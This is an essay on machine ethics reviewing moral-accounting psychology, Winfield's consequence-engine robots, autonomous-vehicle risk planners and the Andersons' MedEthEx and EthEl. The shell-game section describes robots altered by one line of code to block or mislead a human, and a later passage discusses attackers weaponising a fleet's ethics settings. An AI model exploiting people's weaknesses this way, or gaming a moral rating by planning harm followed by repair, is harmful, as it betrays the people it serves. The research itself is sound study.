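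Their last experiment separated the victim's loss from the offender's conduct. In some versions the offender replaced all the stamps, and in others an insurance company paid for them, so the victim lost nothing in either case. When the damage was an accident, the students assigned about the same punishment either way. When the offender had been careless or malicious, they punished him more if the insurance had paid. Replacing the stamps himself seems to have counted partly as a good act or as a punishment already served, but only ten students took part.

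This is awkward for a robot that scores results, because the results for the victim are the same. If the care robot breaks Ben's glasses and its owner's insurer replaces them, Ben has glasses again, but people who think the robot was careless may still want something from the robot or its owner.

### Good deeds as offsets

A good deed can offset a harm without directly repairing it. A passenger who flies across the United States can pay for enough trees to absorb the carbon, and if harms and benefits are added up, the two cancel out. Johnson and Ahn (2021) tested whether people see it that way in *Principles of moral accounting*. They wrote ten stories in which someone does equal amounts of harm and good. In one, a person drops about two pounds of litter and then volunteers to collect two pounds of rubbish. Participants recruited online rated the person in each story from −5 (very much blamed)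 to 5 (very much praised). Each participant saw some stories in one version and some in another.

| Principle | Versions compared | People | Difference in blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial offsetting | Harm alone, or harm followed by equal good | 82 | 1.07 |
| Diminishing sensitivity | Equal good, or twice as much good | 82 | 0.25 |
| Order | Harm then good, or good then harm | 87 | 0.6 |
| Similarity | Good that undoes the same harm, or a related one | 137 | 0.2 |

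The differences are in standard deviations, so 1 is large and 0.2 is small. In each row, people blamed the person less in the version where that person did some good, did more good, did the good after the harm, or undid the same harm.

Collecting the litter greatly reduced blame, but readers still blamed the person somewhat, even though the streets were as clean as before. Collecting four pounds instead of two reduced blame only a little more. The average rating was then still slightly on the side of blame, but not distinguishable from zero. The small effect of doubling the good was reliable across participants but not across the ten stories, so it may be close to zero for some kinds of harm.

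The order effect is clearer. People who collected rubbish first and dropped litter later got more blame than those who did the same things in the reverse order. To test similarity, Johnson and Ahn compared collecting rubbish in the same neighbourhood, collecting it in a different city, and mowing a neighbour's lawn. Blame was lowest when the good deed undid the harm itself. It did not differ reliably between the related good deed in another city and the unrelated one.

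If people simply added up good and bad, they would not blame someone who did as much good as harm, they would praise someone who did twice as much good, and the order and similarity of the actions would not matter. If they instead treated littering as forbidden outright and blamed anyone who did it, that would explain why extra good hardly helps, but not why the first two pounds help so much.

Johnson and Ahn's explanation is that people judge character from conduct because they want to know whom they can trust. Someone who litters and then cleans up seems to feel guilty, while someone who cleans up first seems to think they have earned the right to litter. A person who collects four pounds of litter doesn't seem much nicer than one who collects two.

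In the studies, ratings of character rose and fell with ratings of blame. In a study of carbon offsets with 324 people, character ratings predicted blame about seven times as strongly as did a measure of whether people thought the emissions broke a moral rule. This comparison overstates the support for the theory, because asking whether someone is kind and fair is nearly the same as asking whether they deserve blame.

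A more convincing experiment kept the acts the same and changed the person. Readers learned that Taylor took a flight and then paid for trees, and that Taylor either volunteered regularly at a homeless shelter or cheated on partners and lied to relatives. They blamed Taylor more in the second case, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Inferred character therefore seems to affect blame without explaining all of it. Whether people would infer anything similar about a robot is a separate question.

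### When credit runs out

Johnson and Ahn cite an earlier paper, Riskey and Birnbaum (1974), subtitled "Two rights don't make up for a wrong", for the finding that someone who has done something extremely bad needs many good deeds to restore their reputation, if they can restore it at all. With either a sum or an average, enough good deeds will outweigh anything, so neither rule easily allows for the possibility that a reputation can't be restored. A program would need to limit how much credit good deeds can earn.

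Studies have produced mixed results on whether earlier good deeds reduce blame for a later misdeed. According to HealthDay's *'Heroes' Judged Harshly for Bad Behavior, Study Finds*, the psychologist Kurt Gray found that people who had done many good deeds got as much blame for a misdeed as anyone else, or more. People who had suffered in the past got less blame, even when their suffering had nothing to do with the misdeed. But in a pilot study reported in Effron and Monin's *Letting people off the hook* (2010), earlier good deeds did make observers more forgiving.

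Effron and Monin found that observers excused a blatant wrong only when the wrongdoer's earlier good deeds were of a different kind. For example, having campaigned against teenage drug use helped to excuse sexual harassment, but a blatant wrong in the same area as the good deeds looked hypocritical. Johnson and Ahn found that when the good deed came after the wrong, it made up for more if the two were similar. Both findings could hold if people see cleaning up one's own litter as a sign of remorse and littering after a clean-up campaign as hypocrisy. A program that copied both would have to reverse the effect of similarity depending on which act came first.

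Doing good to make up for a wrong can itself look bad. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, a set of seven experiments, tested the idea that someone who does wrong in public and good in private can seem hypocritical, because the good deeds may have let them feel less guilty than they should. *Moral contamination* (2023) reports that a person's history changes how people see their good deeds but not their bad ones. If that is right, a formula cannot give a good deed a fixed score, because the deed's value depends partly on who did it.

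### Two dilemmas at once

The acts discussed so far were all in the past. A robot deciding what to do can take only one of several possible actions. Bartels's students changed their minds about opening a dam when they saw both options side by side. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, looked for a similar change by putting two trolley problems into one scene.

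In one problem, a large man stands on a trapdoor above a railway track. A switch would drop him in front of a runaway boxcar, killing him but saving five workers. In the other, a switch would divert a boxcar to a side track, killing one worker but saving three. Both actions need only a switch, so a dislike of pushing people can't explain any difference in how people judge them. Some of the 300 participants saw only the first problem, some saw only the second, and some saw both happening at once, with time to reach only one switch.

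| What people saw | Drop the man | Divert the boxcar | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trapdoor | 41% | | 59% |
| Only the side track | | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Both at once | 45% | 18.1% | 37.2% |

People favored diverting much more than dropping the man when they saw one problem at a time, but chose it least often when they saw both. Each choice fits a different principle. Dropping the man saves the most lives. Doing nothing obeys a rule against harming anyone. Only diverting fits the principle of double effect, under which harm may be acceptable as a side effect but not as a means. Barak-Corren and colleagues think this principle loses support because people find it hard to put into words, and look for a simpler one when they have to justify a choice.

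In a second experiment, everyone who had seen both problems also gave a second choice. Most of those who had wanted to do nothing now chose to drop the man: 19 out of 30 when the question was what they would do, and 18 out of 32 when it was what they should do. After that, about 65% of everyone preferred dropping, and about a third preferred diverting. In a third experiment, people gave moral ratings instead of choices. On a scale from 1 to 10, diverting averaged 6.04 and dropping 5.00 when people saw them separately. When asked to compare the two directly, people leaned towards dropping, but only by 0.45 on a scale that ran to 5 in each direction.

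A person could reasonably approve of diverting the boxcar in the first case and not in the second without changing any of their values, because the people who saw both problems faced a different choice. When the side track is the only problem, diverting kills one person and saves three. When both boxcars are rolling, diverting also means leaving the other five to die. Counting everyone on both tracks, four people die if the man drops, six if the boxcar changes track, and eight if nobody does anything.

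This is a reason not to give "divert the boxcar" a fixed score that the program looks up whenever the action is available. The program should score the whole predicted situation, including the people the action would leave without help. However, asking people to compare all the options, as Bartels's results suggested, doesn't make them agree. One large group chose to drop the man and another chose to do nothing, and no single set of weights can reproduce both answers.

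### From a rating to the next action

Several of these regularities would be easy to code. Serious wrongs could get more weight than mild ones. Offsetting could look like this:

Blame = H − k × m × (the smaller of G and H)

where H is the size of the harm and G the size of the good deed. The number k, between 0 and 1, makes the offset partial, and it would be lower when the good deed came first. The number m is 1 when the good deed undoes the same harm and lower when it doesn't. If H is 10, k is 0.7 and m is 1 (invented values), an equal good deed reduces blame from 10 to 3, and a good deed twice the size leaves it at 3. This is slightly too strict, since people did give a little credit for the extra.

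Some evidence also suggests that a single person's moral judgments are orderly enough to copy. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* describes a test of 28 people in which each person's moral choices fitted a consistent ranking, with some random error. A program could store such a ranking as a list of scores.

A program built from these parts might predict fairly well how people would rate a robot's shift after it was over. But using the same rating to choose the robot's next action could go wrong, as even the simple rules show. Suppose the robot has carelessly knocked Ben over, which scores 2 on Birnbaum's scale. It can now reach its charger by waiting for Ann to pass, which is not wrong at all, or by shoving past her, which would score 5.

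If the robot rates its shift by its worst act, the rating is 2 whatever it does to Ann, so it has no reason to wait. If it uses an average and doesn't count waiting as an act, shoving past Ann raises the rating from 2 to 3.5. The range model as printed has the same fault, but raises the rating only to 2.4. Only the sum takes off the same four points for shoving Ann whether or not the robot has already hurt Ben. The sum is a poor description of how people rate pairs of wrongs, but it is a better guide to what to do next because what the robot has already done doesn't affect the comparison.

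Offsetting creates a different problem when the robot can plan both acts in advance. People are more lenient when the good deed comes second, so a robot programmed to get a good rating would do the harm first. If that leniency depends on signs of remorse, a repair planned before the harm doesn't deserve it. Hommers and Anderson report related studies in which adults rated an offender who had ruined many stamps and replaced them all as better than one who had ruined a few and replaced them all, so a robot that maximised this rating would ruin more stamps. The raters also knew that the stamps had been replaced, whereas a robot that does harm now and plans to repair it later may be unable to.

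A robot can still take into account what it has done. Hommers and Anderson point out that W. D. Ross counted making amends among the prima facie duties, and such a duty is easier to use in making a choice than a balance of credit and blame. If the robot has spilled Ann's painkiller, the program can add a reason to fetch another one before starting the next job. Fetching it would not excuse the robot for being careless with Ben.

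## Robots that score the predicted results of each action

A program that rates the robot's whole shift can favour shoving past Ann. A program that rates only what will happen next avoids this, but it needs a prediction for every action the robot could take. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that made such predictions as it drove, with other robots standing in for people. As far as Winfield knows, this was the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot.

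### How the consequence engine works

The robot, called A after Asimov, shares an arena with a hole and a second robot, H, which stands in for a human. H can't detect the hole. A's consequence engine contains three models:

- The world model is a map of the arena, including the hole, with enough physics to move things around in it.
- The robot model is a simulated A that runs an exact copy of the real robot's control program.
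- The model of the human is a simulated H that keeps going in a straight line at its present speed.

Every half second, the engine restarts from the current positions of both robots. For each action A could take next, it simulates the following 10 seconds and records what happens to A and to H. An evaluator converts each outcome into a danger code between 0 (safe) and 10 (fatal). Once the engine has simulated every action, separate logic compares the codes and passes the result to A's ordinary controller.

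The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in half a second, enough to test 30 actions for 10 seconds each. H covers only 70 centimetres in 10 seconds, but simulating each action for longer would have left time to test fewer of them.

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with an example in which a human is walking towards the hole and the robot has only four actions. The last column is the sum of the two codes.

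| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in | 20 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human | 8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the human's safety depends on what the robot does, so the robot turns right, into the human's path.

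Turning right also has the lowest combined danger, as Winfield notes, so the example doesn't show whether the robot follows a ranking or a sum. The two methods would lead to different actions if the collision did more damage to the robot. If the robot's score were 7 instead of 4, the sum for turning right would be 11. A robot that minimised the sum would then stay out of the way and let the human fall, while a robot that followed the ranking would still move into the collision.

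Any difference in the human's danger, however small, triggers the rule's second branch, which ignores the robot's own safety. The robot would drive into the hole if doing so lowered the human's danger from 1 to 0.

Winfield and colleagues think the rule matches Asimov's first law remarkably well. In this example, the robot has to either hurt the human or let the human fall. Its choice depends on the 4 that the designers assigned to a collision. If they had chosen 10, perhaps because the human was an old man with brittle bones, all four actions would have been equally dangerous for him and the robot would have chosen the action safest for itself. The codes also put harm the robot does on the same scale as harm it allows, although many people judge the two differently.

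Winfield asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper whether such a robot was ethical. Her answer appears in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). She classed the robot as consequentialist, since it judges actions only by their results, and thought it could count as ethical in a limited sense because results matter to some extent in any plausible moral theory.

### One robot in danger, then two

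The arena for the real trials measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in A's software. A tracking system supplied each robot's position, and the simulator ran on a laptop because A's computer wasn't powerful enough. Winfield and colleagues had programmed the map in advance, so A could not have responded to a change in the arena.

The 30 actions were points that A could drive to, in a grid covering a square metre around the hole and A's goal. One function scored each point by how close it was to the goal. When the simulation showed another robot in danger, a second, stronger function favoured points closer to that robot, and the program added the two scores. So the robot relied partly on a weighted sum, although the published rule reads like a ranking.

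In the first trial, A was alone and drove around the hole every time. In the second, H headed straight for the hole. A left its route, got in front of H, and triggered H's collision avoidance, which turned H away. A then went on to its goal. This worked in every run. The "collision" that the table scores as 4 was only a near miss.

The third trial added a second stand-in for a human, H2. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole and headed for it at the same time. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that in 33 runs A saved one robot in 16, both in 3, and neither in 14. That makes 22 rescues out of a possible 66.

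Videos of the failures showed that A had time to save one robot. It started towards one, turned towards the other almost at once, and lost so much time that it reached neither. Winfield calls this dithering. The engine keeps no record of its last choice, so a tiny change in position can reverse the decision every half second. A did best when small differences between the robots' starts led it to register one as endangered first, which gave it time to commit to that robot before the other also registered as endangered.

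The engine's lack of memory also made the second trial work. H doesn't drive perfectly straight, so a prediction made only once would soon be wrong. Because the engine starts afresh every half second, it corrects its error as A gets closer.

### Stopping the dithering

A can lose both robots after only a few changes of direction. Suppose H is four seconds' drive to A's right, H2 is four seconds' drive to its left, and both will reach the hole in five seconds. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) A drives towards H for half a second, then towards H2 for half a second, and then repeats both moves. After two seconds A is back where it started, still four seconds from each robot. Only three seconds are left, so it can't reach either in time.

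A reader of Winfield's post suggested a remedy from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*. A robot that faces an exact tie chooses at random and then sticks to its choice. In the example, this always saves one robot and favours neither. But if A chose H and H turned away from the hole a second later, A would keep chasing H while H2 fell in.

A penalty for switching is more flexible. Suppose a robot that falls in scores 10 and one that A intercepts scores 4, so the total danger is 14 whichever one A saves. If tracking errors can move each total up or down by 1 point, the two totals can differ by as much as 2, and A may turn back and forth. Adding 3 points to any action that abandons the current target prevents this.

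The same 3-point penalty for switching doesn't stop A from changing course when it should. Suppose H turns away by itself. If A keeps going after H, H2 falls in, for a total of 10. Switching to H2 scores 4 plus the 3-point penalty, or 7, so A switches. With a penalty of more than 6, A would have stayed with H. The designer must therefore set the penalty higher than the errors but lower than the differences that matter, which requires knowing roughly how large each is.

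Winfield and colleagues gave A no rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That makes sense if, for example, one of the two is a child. But in 14 runs A saved neither robot because it kept changing targets, and we don't need an ethical theory to know that saving either one would have been better.

### The Ethical Layer

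In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the method to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. They call their version the Ethical Layer because it sits on top of the robot's ordinary control program and can override where the robot is going. Keeping it separate also lets engineers inspect it by itself.

The arena contained two tables, A and B, and the experimenters could designate either as dangerous. About once a second, the layer inferred from the "human" robot's gaze which table that robot was walking to. It then considered up to five destinations for the ethical robot: the two tables and three points along the human's path. For each one, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming they would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. The ethical robot could walk more than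 twice as fast as the human, which gave it time to intercept.

The layer scored the safety of each robot by its final distance from the danger, using the formula

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance in metres. A robot at the dangerous table scores 0.08, one a quarter of a metre away scores 0.5, and one half a metre away scores 0.92. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the two constants arbitrarily and say that other values give similar results.

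If the human's predicted safety is above 0.75, the value of an action depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it follows any order it has received. If the human's safety is 0.75 or lower, the value of the action is simply the human's safety. Four experiments tested whether this reproduced the order of Asimov's laws:

| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Robot is heading for the dangerous table, human stands still | Went to the safe table |
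| Obedience | The same, but the human orders the robot to the dangerous table | Went to the dangerous table |
| Human safety | Human walks to the dangerous table | Stopped the human, then went on to its own goal |
| Safety and obedience | The same, but the human has ordered the robot to the other table | Stopped the human first, then obeyed |

The robot passed all four with the same code. In the third, it went closer to the danger than the human did.

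The formula can make the robot put its own safety ahead of the human's, although Vanderelst and Winfield say that it makes the robot consider its own safety only when this does not lead to harm or disobedience. Suppose one action leaves the human at 0.9 but takes the robot right up to the danger, while another leaves the human at 0.7 with the robot far away. With no order in force, the first action is worth at most 0.08 and the second is worth 0.7, so the robot would choose the second and leave the human less safe. None of the four experiments included such a case.

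The layer also guarded against needless switching by redirecting the robot only if the best option was at least 0.2 better than the next best. If rescuing H and rescuing H2 are equally good, neither leads by 0.2, so the layer would leave the robot heading wherever it was going before. A penalty for switching instead compares the best option with the action in progress, so the robot can start a rescue even when the two are tied.

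*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, describes a further test in which two humans walked towards two dangerous places. The robot saved the slower human, who was further from danger, although it would have been reasonable to stop the closer one first and then go after the other. The designers had not foreseen this behaviour.

The scoring formula explains the result. Suppose the robot can stop the faster human 0.4 metres from danger or the slower one 1 metre away (invented distances), and whoever it doesn't stop reaches the danger, which scores 0.08. Saving the faster human then gives a total of 0.82 + 0.08 = 0.90, and saving the slower one gives 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08. The layer scored only one action at a time, so its scores left out the chance to save the slower human afterwards.

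Vanderelst and Winfield recommend formal verification to catch such surprises. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes how Dennis and colleagues had already rebuilt a version of the consequence engine so that it could be examined by a model checker, a program that searches through a system's possible behaviours. Model checking would help, but it tests a system only against written requirements, so it could have found this fault only if somebody had thought to require that the robot save the human in more urgent danger first.

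### Changing one line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) used almost the same mechanism in a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One NAO robot played the human and had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. A second NAO, the assistant, knew the answer. It could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button, and the robot playing the human was programmed to go wherever the assistant pointed.

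The assistant scored each predicted result by how far the two robots would end up from the wrong button. In the table, q is the value of an action, h is the human's score and e is the assistant's score.

| Version | Value of an action | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q = h | Does nothing | Points to the right one |
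| Competitive | q = e | Walks there itself and blocks the human | Walks to the right one itself |
| Aggressive | q = −h | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

The versions differ by only one line of code. In terms of Gips's weighted sum, the ethical assistant gives the human a weight of 1 and itself 0, the competitive one reverses these weights, and the aggressive one gives the human a weight of −1. Unlike the competitive assistant, which benefits from its behaviour, the aggressive one does harm without benefiting itself.

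Vanderelst and Winfield call the result hardly surprising, since helping and harming people both require predicting what they will do. They worry that, as the predictions improve, a robot that understands people's weaknesses and preferences well enough to protect them would also be well equipped to exploit them.

### Weighing risks on the road

A self-driving car needs finer measures of danger than the rough danger codes that can work in a toy arena, because almost everything it does puts somebody at a small risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many possible paths, calculates each road user's risk on each path, chooses the path with the best score, and starts again at the next time step.

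The risk to a person from a possible collision is

R = p × H

where p is the probability of the collision and H is the harm it would do, from 0 to 1. For a whole path, the planner uses the highest value of R at any moment. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain that is, in place of the consequence engine's straight line.

Geisslinger and colleagues based H on the probability of a serious injury, which they estimated from American crash records. This probability depends on the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 90-kilogram cyclist and bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 94% of the speed at which they meet, and the car's by about 6%. The model does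 not include age or gender, and does not rank death against lifelong disability.

The planner first applies a limit on acceptable risk, which must be above zero because a car that accepted no risk could never move. It rejects overtaking a cyclist if that would put the cyclist above the limit and the car can stay behind instead. If every path exceeds the limit, the car may still choose one, but it then considers only risk, not speed or comfort. The program therefore always has a path to choose, which an absolute veto would not guarantee.

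Among the remaining paths, the planner adds costs for risk, comfort and progress. The cost for risk is itself a weighted sum based on four principles:

- Overall risk is the average of everyone's risk.
- Equality is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- Maximin is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The planner raises this number to a power to reduce its influence, since otherwise remote possibilities would dominate.
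- Responsibility is a discount on the risk of people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

The first three principles have weights of w_B, w_E and w_M. The responsibility discount uses the same weight as overall risk.

Changing these weights can change the path, even if every prediction stays the same. Suppose a car can pass close to a cyclist or move over towards an oncoming van. In the first case, the cyclist's risk is 7 in a thousand and the passenger's is 1, and the greatest possible harm is 0.5. In the second, the cyclist's risk is 5 and the passenger's is 6, and the greatest harm is 0.6. With harm raised to the tenth power and nobody at fault, the costs in thousandths are as follows (all numbers are invented, and the car takes the path with the lower cost):

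| w_B | w_E | w_M | Close to the cyclist | Close to the van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **4** | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | **6.5** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | **11** | 12.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 17 | **13.5** |

The choice changes with every row. The power of 10 acts as another hidden weight, because with a power of 1 the maximin cost would be about a hundred times the others and would alone determine the choice.

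Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner will never try to increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit. However, their formula for overall risk divides by the number of road users, while the printed formula for the responsibility discount doesn't. If the cyclist above is 80% responsible, overall risk minus the discount is 4 − 5.6 = −1.6. Raising the cyclist's risk from 7 to 9 lowers the result to −2.2, so these two terms together reward the car for endangering the cyclist. Dividing the discount by the number of road users gives 1.2 and 1.4 instead, which restores the intended behaviour.

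Geisslinger and colleagues analysed the effect of the principles in 2,000 scenarios. They report that a planner that favours its own passengers can increase the risk to weaker road users. This matters commercially because people have a reason to prefer a car that protects them whatever the risk to others.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) cites a commentary arguing that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles may conflict in certain situations. The paper itself criticises the planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. The planner may correctly predict that overtaking through another driver's blind spot is safe, but the other driver doesn't know what the car is about to do.

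The car's planning software calculates two risks for each pair of road users. The first uses the car's uncertainty about the other person and the harm to the car's own passengers. The second uses the other person's uncertainty about the car and the harm to that person. An egoistic planner minimises the first, an altruistic planner minimises the second, and a collective planner minimises the average of the two.

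Tolksdorf and colleagues tested these planners in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merges and on motorways. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by between 8.4% and 22.3%, depending on how uncertain those road users were about the car. It increased the car's own risk by between 7.5% and 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the highest combined risk because it put so much risk on the car.

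The collective planner minimises combined risk, so it could be expected to do well on that measure. The size of the trade-off is more informative, and it suggests that a car can reduce the risk to others with only a modest increase in risk to its passengers. However, the other vehicles didn't react to the car in these simulations, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. Some of the reduction in risk may also reflect the car seeming less unpredictable to others, so injuries may not fall by as much.

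### Later consequence engines

More recent systems keep the 2014 robot's basic loop but improve its parts. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a system that predicts physical results, such as whether an object will stay where a robot puts it. For each location, the system runs many simulations with different physical properties and averages the scores, whereas Winfield's robot ran one simulation per action. It then estimates scores for places between the sampled locations, so the robot can look for a better spot nearby.

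*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) puts a consequence engine into the control system of a robot arm. A learned model estimates the ethical risk of the arm's next action, and symbolic rules check the decision. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) objects that such engines judge only single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far the robot's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable.

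Predicting the results of an action remains difficult. According to *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026), robots still need to reason about consequences as basic as whether an object will slip. The paper argues that a predicted future should be accurate about whatever decides success or failure, not just look realistic. A robot that scores a realistic but wrong prediction will choose badly even if its moral weights are good.

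### Whether anyone should build them

In 2015, Winfield wrote on Robohub that explicit ethical agents had "huge potential for good". The shell game experiments changed his mind, and he explained why in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018). In his 2025 talk, he thought ethical robots were unlikely to leave the laboratory for some years, and he said in the title that we probably shouldn't build them.

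He worries that a dishonest manufacturer could hide unethical behaviour in a robot to exploit its users. He also worries that owners or technicians could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose, so he thinks users should have no access to them. He considers hacking the most serious danger, because an attacker who reached the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars could turn them into weapons. Encryption would help, as would having the robot check its rules with a secure server and work without explicit ethics if the check fails. But he doubts that either would stop a determined attacker willing to steal the keys.

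Winfield accepts that hackers can attack any robot, but he thinks an ethical one is easier to turn into a weapon because a few rules control so much of its behaviour. That is plausible for a simple machine that only stops when something is in its way, since making it ethical means adding a model of people. It is less convincing for a self-driving car, which has to predict where a cyclist will be to avoid hitting them. An attacker who controlled the steering could use that prediction whether or not the car had an ethical cost function.

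Geisslinger and colleagues also reply that motion planning distributes risk among road users at least implicitly. If engineers remove the ethical terms, the car still passes the cyclist at some distance, and that distance still divides the risk between the cyclist and the passengers, but nobody can look up the weights and object to them.

Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019) expresses doubt that we will ever really need robots with an ethical sense, but favours continuing the research because it may shed light on ethics. The research has continued, and FEAR, a workshop on formal ethical agents and robots, scheduled its third meeting for November 2026 in Manchester.

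The replies weaken Winfield's case against ethical cars more than his case for locking the settings. Geisslinger and colleagues disagree with him about locking them. They want to let the weights vary between cultures, or even between individuals, though they say that how much variation to allow needs more research. A regulator could set the weights for a whole country and prevent owners from changing them. That would stop a driver from setting the cyclist's weight to zero, but a single successful attack could then affect every car.

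## Where the numbers come from: expert cases and public votes

Somebody has to choose a robot's settings before a regulator can lock them. A designer who doesn't want to make up numbers can collect verdicts on particular cases and have a program find weights or rules that reproduce those verdicts. Researchers have collected such verdicts from a few ethicists and from millions of visitors to a website.

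### Learning a principle from four cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began with a program called Jeremy, described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). The user estimates how much pleasure each action would bring each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results. The Andersons thought a machine could do this calculation at least as well as a person, but they rejected the theory behind it because it could permit killing one person to save five.

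Anderson and colleagues preferred Ross's prima facie duties. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, which lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, so the researchers looked for a procedure to settle those conflicts. Their system, MedEthEx, works out a rule from ethicists' verdicts on cases.

In every case, a competent adult refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The health worker has duties to prevent harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

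The system learned from four cases. The numbers below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order. The last column shows the better action's numbers minus the worse one's.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Better action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
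| A drug that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

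The program finds its rule by inductive logic programming, a method for drawing general rules from examples. It begins with the rule that every action is preferable to every other. That rule fits the four correct verdicts, but it also fits the four wrong ones the program creates by swapping the actions. The program then sets minimum differences for the duties and raises them until no wrong verdict fits. If the change also excludes a correct verdict, the program adds another clause to cover it.

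MedEthEx ended up with four clauses. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these is true:

- Its autonomy difference is at least 3.
- Its harm difference is at least −1, its benefit difference at least −3 and its autonomy difference at least −1.
- Its harm difference is at least 1 and its autonomy difference at least −2.
- Its benefit difference is at least 3 and its autonomy difference at least −2.

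In ordinary language, the health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or lose a large benefit.

The dilemma has only 18 versions, because the harm and the lost benefit can each be absent, moderate or severe, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson report that the principle gives the correct answer in the 14 versions that were not used to train the program. They believe that nobody had stated the principle before, although it was implicit in what ethicists already thought.

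### Why a weighted sum failed

Anderson and colleagues chose logic partly because they found that a simple weight for each duty could not express how the duties are related. The four cases are enough to show this. Let h, b and a be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. To accept the religious patient's refusal, a program needs

4h + 4b < 3a

and to challenge the cancer patient's refusal, it needs 2h + 2b > 2a, which is the same as

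4h + 4b > 4a

Both can't be true if autonomy has a positive weight, and a negative weight contradicts the other two cases.

However, this result depends on the scale. A sum can match the ethicists' verdicts, but only if the designers stretch the autonomy scale until the sum behaves like the rule. Accepting a refusal scores 2 for autonomy if the refusal is fully autonomous and 1 if it isn't. If full autonomy scored 6 instead of 2, weights of 1.05 for harm, 0.55 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 verdicts. Full autonomy would then outweigh the worst harm and the greatest loss of benefit together, so it would work as a veto within this dilemma.

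### A robot that reminds patients to take medicine

Anderson and Anderson also used the principle in EthEl, an elder care system that reminds patients to take their medicine. Instead of trying again to change a patient's mind, EthEl tells a supervisor, such as a doctor.

The doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm missing it could do, the greatest benefit the dose could bring, and how many hours each effect takes. As time passes, EthEl raises the values for harm and benefit. It reminds the patient once the principle ranks reminding above keeping quiet. If the patient ignores the reminder, EthEl accepts this until the principle ranks telling the doctor higher.

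In this example, Ann refuses a dose, the effect of missing it builds up steadily over eight hours, and the robot doesn't classify her refusal as fully autonomous. The numbers below come from applying the clauses above to four invented drugs.

| What the dose does | Largest difference between telling and not telling | Difference needed | When the robot tells the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents severe harm | 4 | 1 | After 2 hours |
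| Prevents moderate harm | 2 | 1 | After 4 hours |
| Brings a large benefit | 4 | 3 | After 6 hours |
| Brings a small benefit | 2 | 3 | Never |

This is sensible behaviour, and the robot can explain it by naming the clause it applied. But the doctor's entries don't include Ann's reason for refusing. If she understands the risk and has decided that the side effects aren't worth it, the medical principle requires the robot to respect her decision, however severe the harm. If she is confused, the principle requires the robot to call the doctor. The robot therefore has to tell these cases apart, which is hard even for a nurse who knows her.

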